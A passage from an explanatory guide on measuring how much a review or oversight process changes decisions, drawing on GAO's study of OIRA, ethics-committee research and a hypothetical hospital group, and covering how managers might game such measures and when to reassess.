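An assessor who starts from the submitted proposals can mistake an influential review for a ceremonial one. *Rulemaking* (2003), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, examined OIRA, the White House office that reviews federal agencies' draft rules. OIRA said it could have its greatest influence in informal reviews, before an agency formally submitted a draft. But it held that agencies had to document only the changes made during formal review, which could last just one day.

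OIRA warned that disclosing changes from informal reviews could have a "chilling effect" on its discussions with agencies. GAO found no evidence of this where agencies already disclosed such changes, and recommended that all agencies do so. An organisation could similarly record the changes that reviewers prompt in early drafts without recording every conversation.

The Israeli military's ethics committee for medical research has a formal stage for early advice, in which specialists, lawyers and technical writers help researchers turn an idea into a proposal that can meet its standards. Hassidim, Kayouf and colleagues (2016), in *Ethical standards for medical research in the Israeli military*, counted 377 proposals that entered this stage from 2013 to 2015. The advisers exempted 35 and found 13 unsuitable. The committee then cleared 310 of the remaining 329, or 94%.

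The early advice may not explain this high approval rate. Hassidim and colleagues say that its effect on the rate is hard to estimate, and committees elsewhere approved 83% to 95% of proposals in the studies they cite.

Suppose dated drafts show that teams at the hospital group fixed another 30 material faults before submission because a reviewer had raised them, and that all 30 fixes are still in place. The group would then have made lasting changes for 37 of 80 findings, or 46%. If the only evidence is a manager's statement that "we sort most things out beforehand", the assessor should leave the figure at 14% and mention the claim.

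A claim that teams have learned what reviewers want is easier to check, because their first drafts should improve if it is true. *How to make study documents clear and relevant* describes a service in which patients and carers review documents for medical studies. Of 99 documents, 97 needed changes, and later submissions contained slightly more jargon than earlier ones. An assessor should compare drafts from the same team where possible, since a new team has had no chance to learn from earlier reviews.

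### Mistaking many small changes for influence

Counting changes can lead to the opposite error. OIRA's database listed 71 rules from nine agencies as changed during its reviews in the year to June 2002, but it listed a rule as changed even if the only change was a corrected legal citation. GAO examined the 71 rules and found that OIRA's suggestions had significantly changed the scope, impact, or estimated costs and benefits of only 17. For another 34, OIRA's most important suggestions affected the explanatory text. For the remaining 20, it had suggested minor changes or none.

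GAO also separated OIRA's suggestions from changes the agencies made themselves. While OIRA was reviewing a rule on emissions from coating metal furniture, the Environmental Protection Agency reanalysed its data and relaxed the limits. GAO would have counted this as a significant change if OIRA had suggested it, but OIRA mainly contributed to the explanatory text.

Ethics committees also request many routine changes. Ravina, Deuel and colleagues (2010) found in *Local IRB Review of a Multicenter Trial* that 76% of the changes local committees made to the consent form for a trial of a Parkinson's disease treatment reflected standard institutional material. In the Israeli study, 40 of 54 revisions on informed consent were technical and added a simple declaration. But a simple declaration can matter. One told soldiers that refusing to take part would not affect their military service, which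 a conscript may badly need to know.

The assessor should therefore ask what a change does for the people affected, however short the change is. The scale of change from the third test helps sort the hospital group's 14 changes.

| Type of change | Approved | In force after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 5 | 4 |
| Added monitoring | 3 | 1 |
| Binding condition or narrower use | 6 | 2 |

The changes that restricted the systems lapsed more often than the changes to wording, perhaps because nobody benefits from deleting a sentence from a user guide. Only two of the 50 findings led to a lasting restriction. This supports the conclusion that the board shouldn't rely on the review to protect patients.

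### How people can game the measures

Managers who know how an assessor measures influence can improve the figures without improving the review. Suppose the hospital group's product teams arrange for colleagues to raise 20 easy objections, then accept them all and keep the resulting changes in place. If the assessor counts these objections, the overall rate rises from 14% (7 of 50) to 39% (27 of 70), although every original fault remains.

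The rate also rises if staff stop recording findings that led to no lasting change. Leaving out 25 of them doubles it to seven of 25, or 28%.

| Measure | How to inflate it | What counters this |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that reach the decision-maker | Attach every test report in a 300-page appendix | Ask the decision-maker, without the file, to name the main risks |
| Reasoned answers | Have a friendly colleague ask questions that the team has prepared for | Start from the independent reader's list of findings, not the questions in the minutes |
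| Changes to the terms | Put in an unnecessary feature or an obvious fault, then concede it | Compare the proposal with earlier budgets, orders and training plans |
| Changes still in force | Choose conditions that are easy to keep, or report them as met without checking | Test the running system without notice, starting with the strictest conditions |
| Reconstruction | Write complete but uninformative files, or add reasons later | Check dates, and ask the outsider to explain the main dispute |
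| Overall rate | Record fewer findings | Search tickets, complaints and test results for findings that reviewers never listed |

The independent reader is the main protection against planted objections, and should judge whether a finding matters without knowing who raised it or whether the team accepted it. The assessor should still ask where suspiciously easy faults came from, because a team can plant a fault that does warrant a change.

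Reviewers can also game the measures by demanding unnecessary changes to look influential. This delays useful systems and gives teams a reason to avoid review. To check for it, the assessor can ask the independent reader to judge a sample of the committee's demands and report how many were unnecessary.

It also helps to avoid tying bonuses to the scores. If a manager's pay depends on the overall rate, the easiest way to raise that rate is usually to change what staff write down.

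### When to repeat the assessment

A second assessment of the same size may not show whether the review has improved. If the hospital group's overall rate doubled from 14% to 28%, with 50 findings in each round, the margin of error on the 14-point difference would be about 16 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, the group would need about 130 findings in each round if the findings were independent. It would need more in practice because findings about the same system are alike.

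The group should check specific repairs more often than it repeats the whole assessment. It should check the seven serious faults within days or weeks. Besides the retests after each update, the assessor can test a few binding conditions without notice each quarter.

A full repeat has to wait until about a year after the group repairs its process. At 40 proposals a year, the group needs six months to collect 20 new ones, and changes to the last of these need another six months in use before the assessor can tell whether they lasted.

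Some events justify an earlier assessment, such as a new medical director, a reorganisation of the review committee, a serious incident, or a proposal for a kind of system the reviewers haven't seen before. GAO's 2025 revision of the internal control standards for US federal agencies requires managers to document how they identify, analyse and respond to risks from significant changes. The hospital group could similarly list the events that trigger an early assessment and name someone outside the product teams who can order one.
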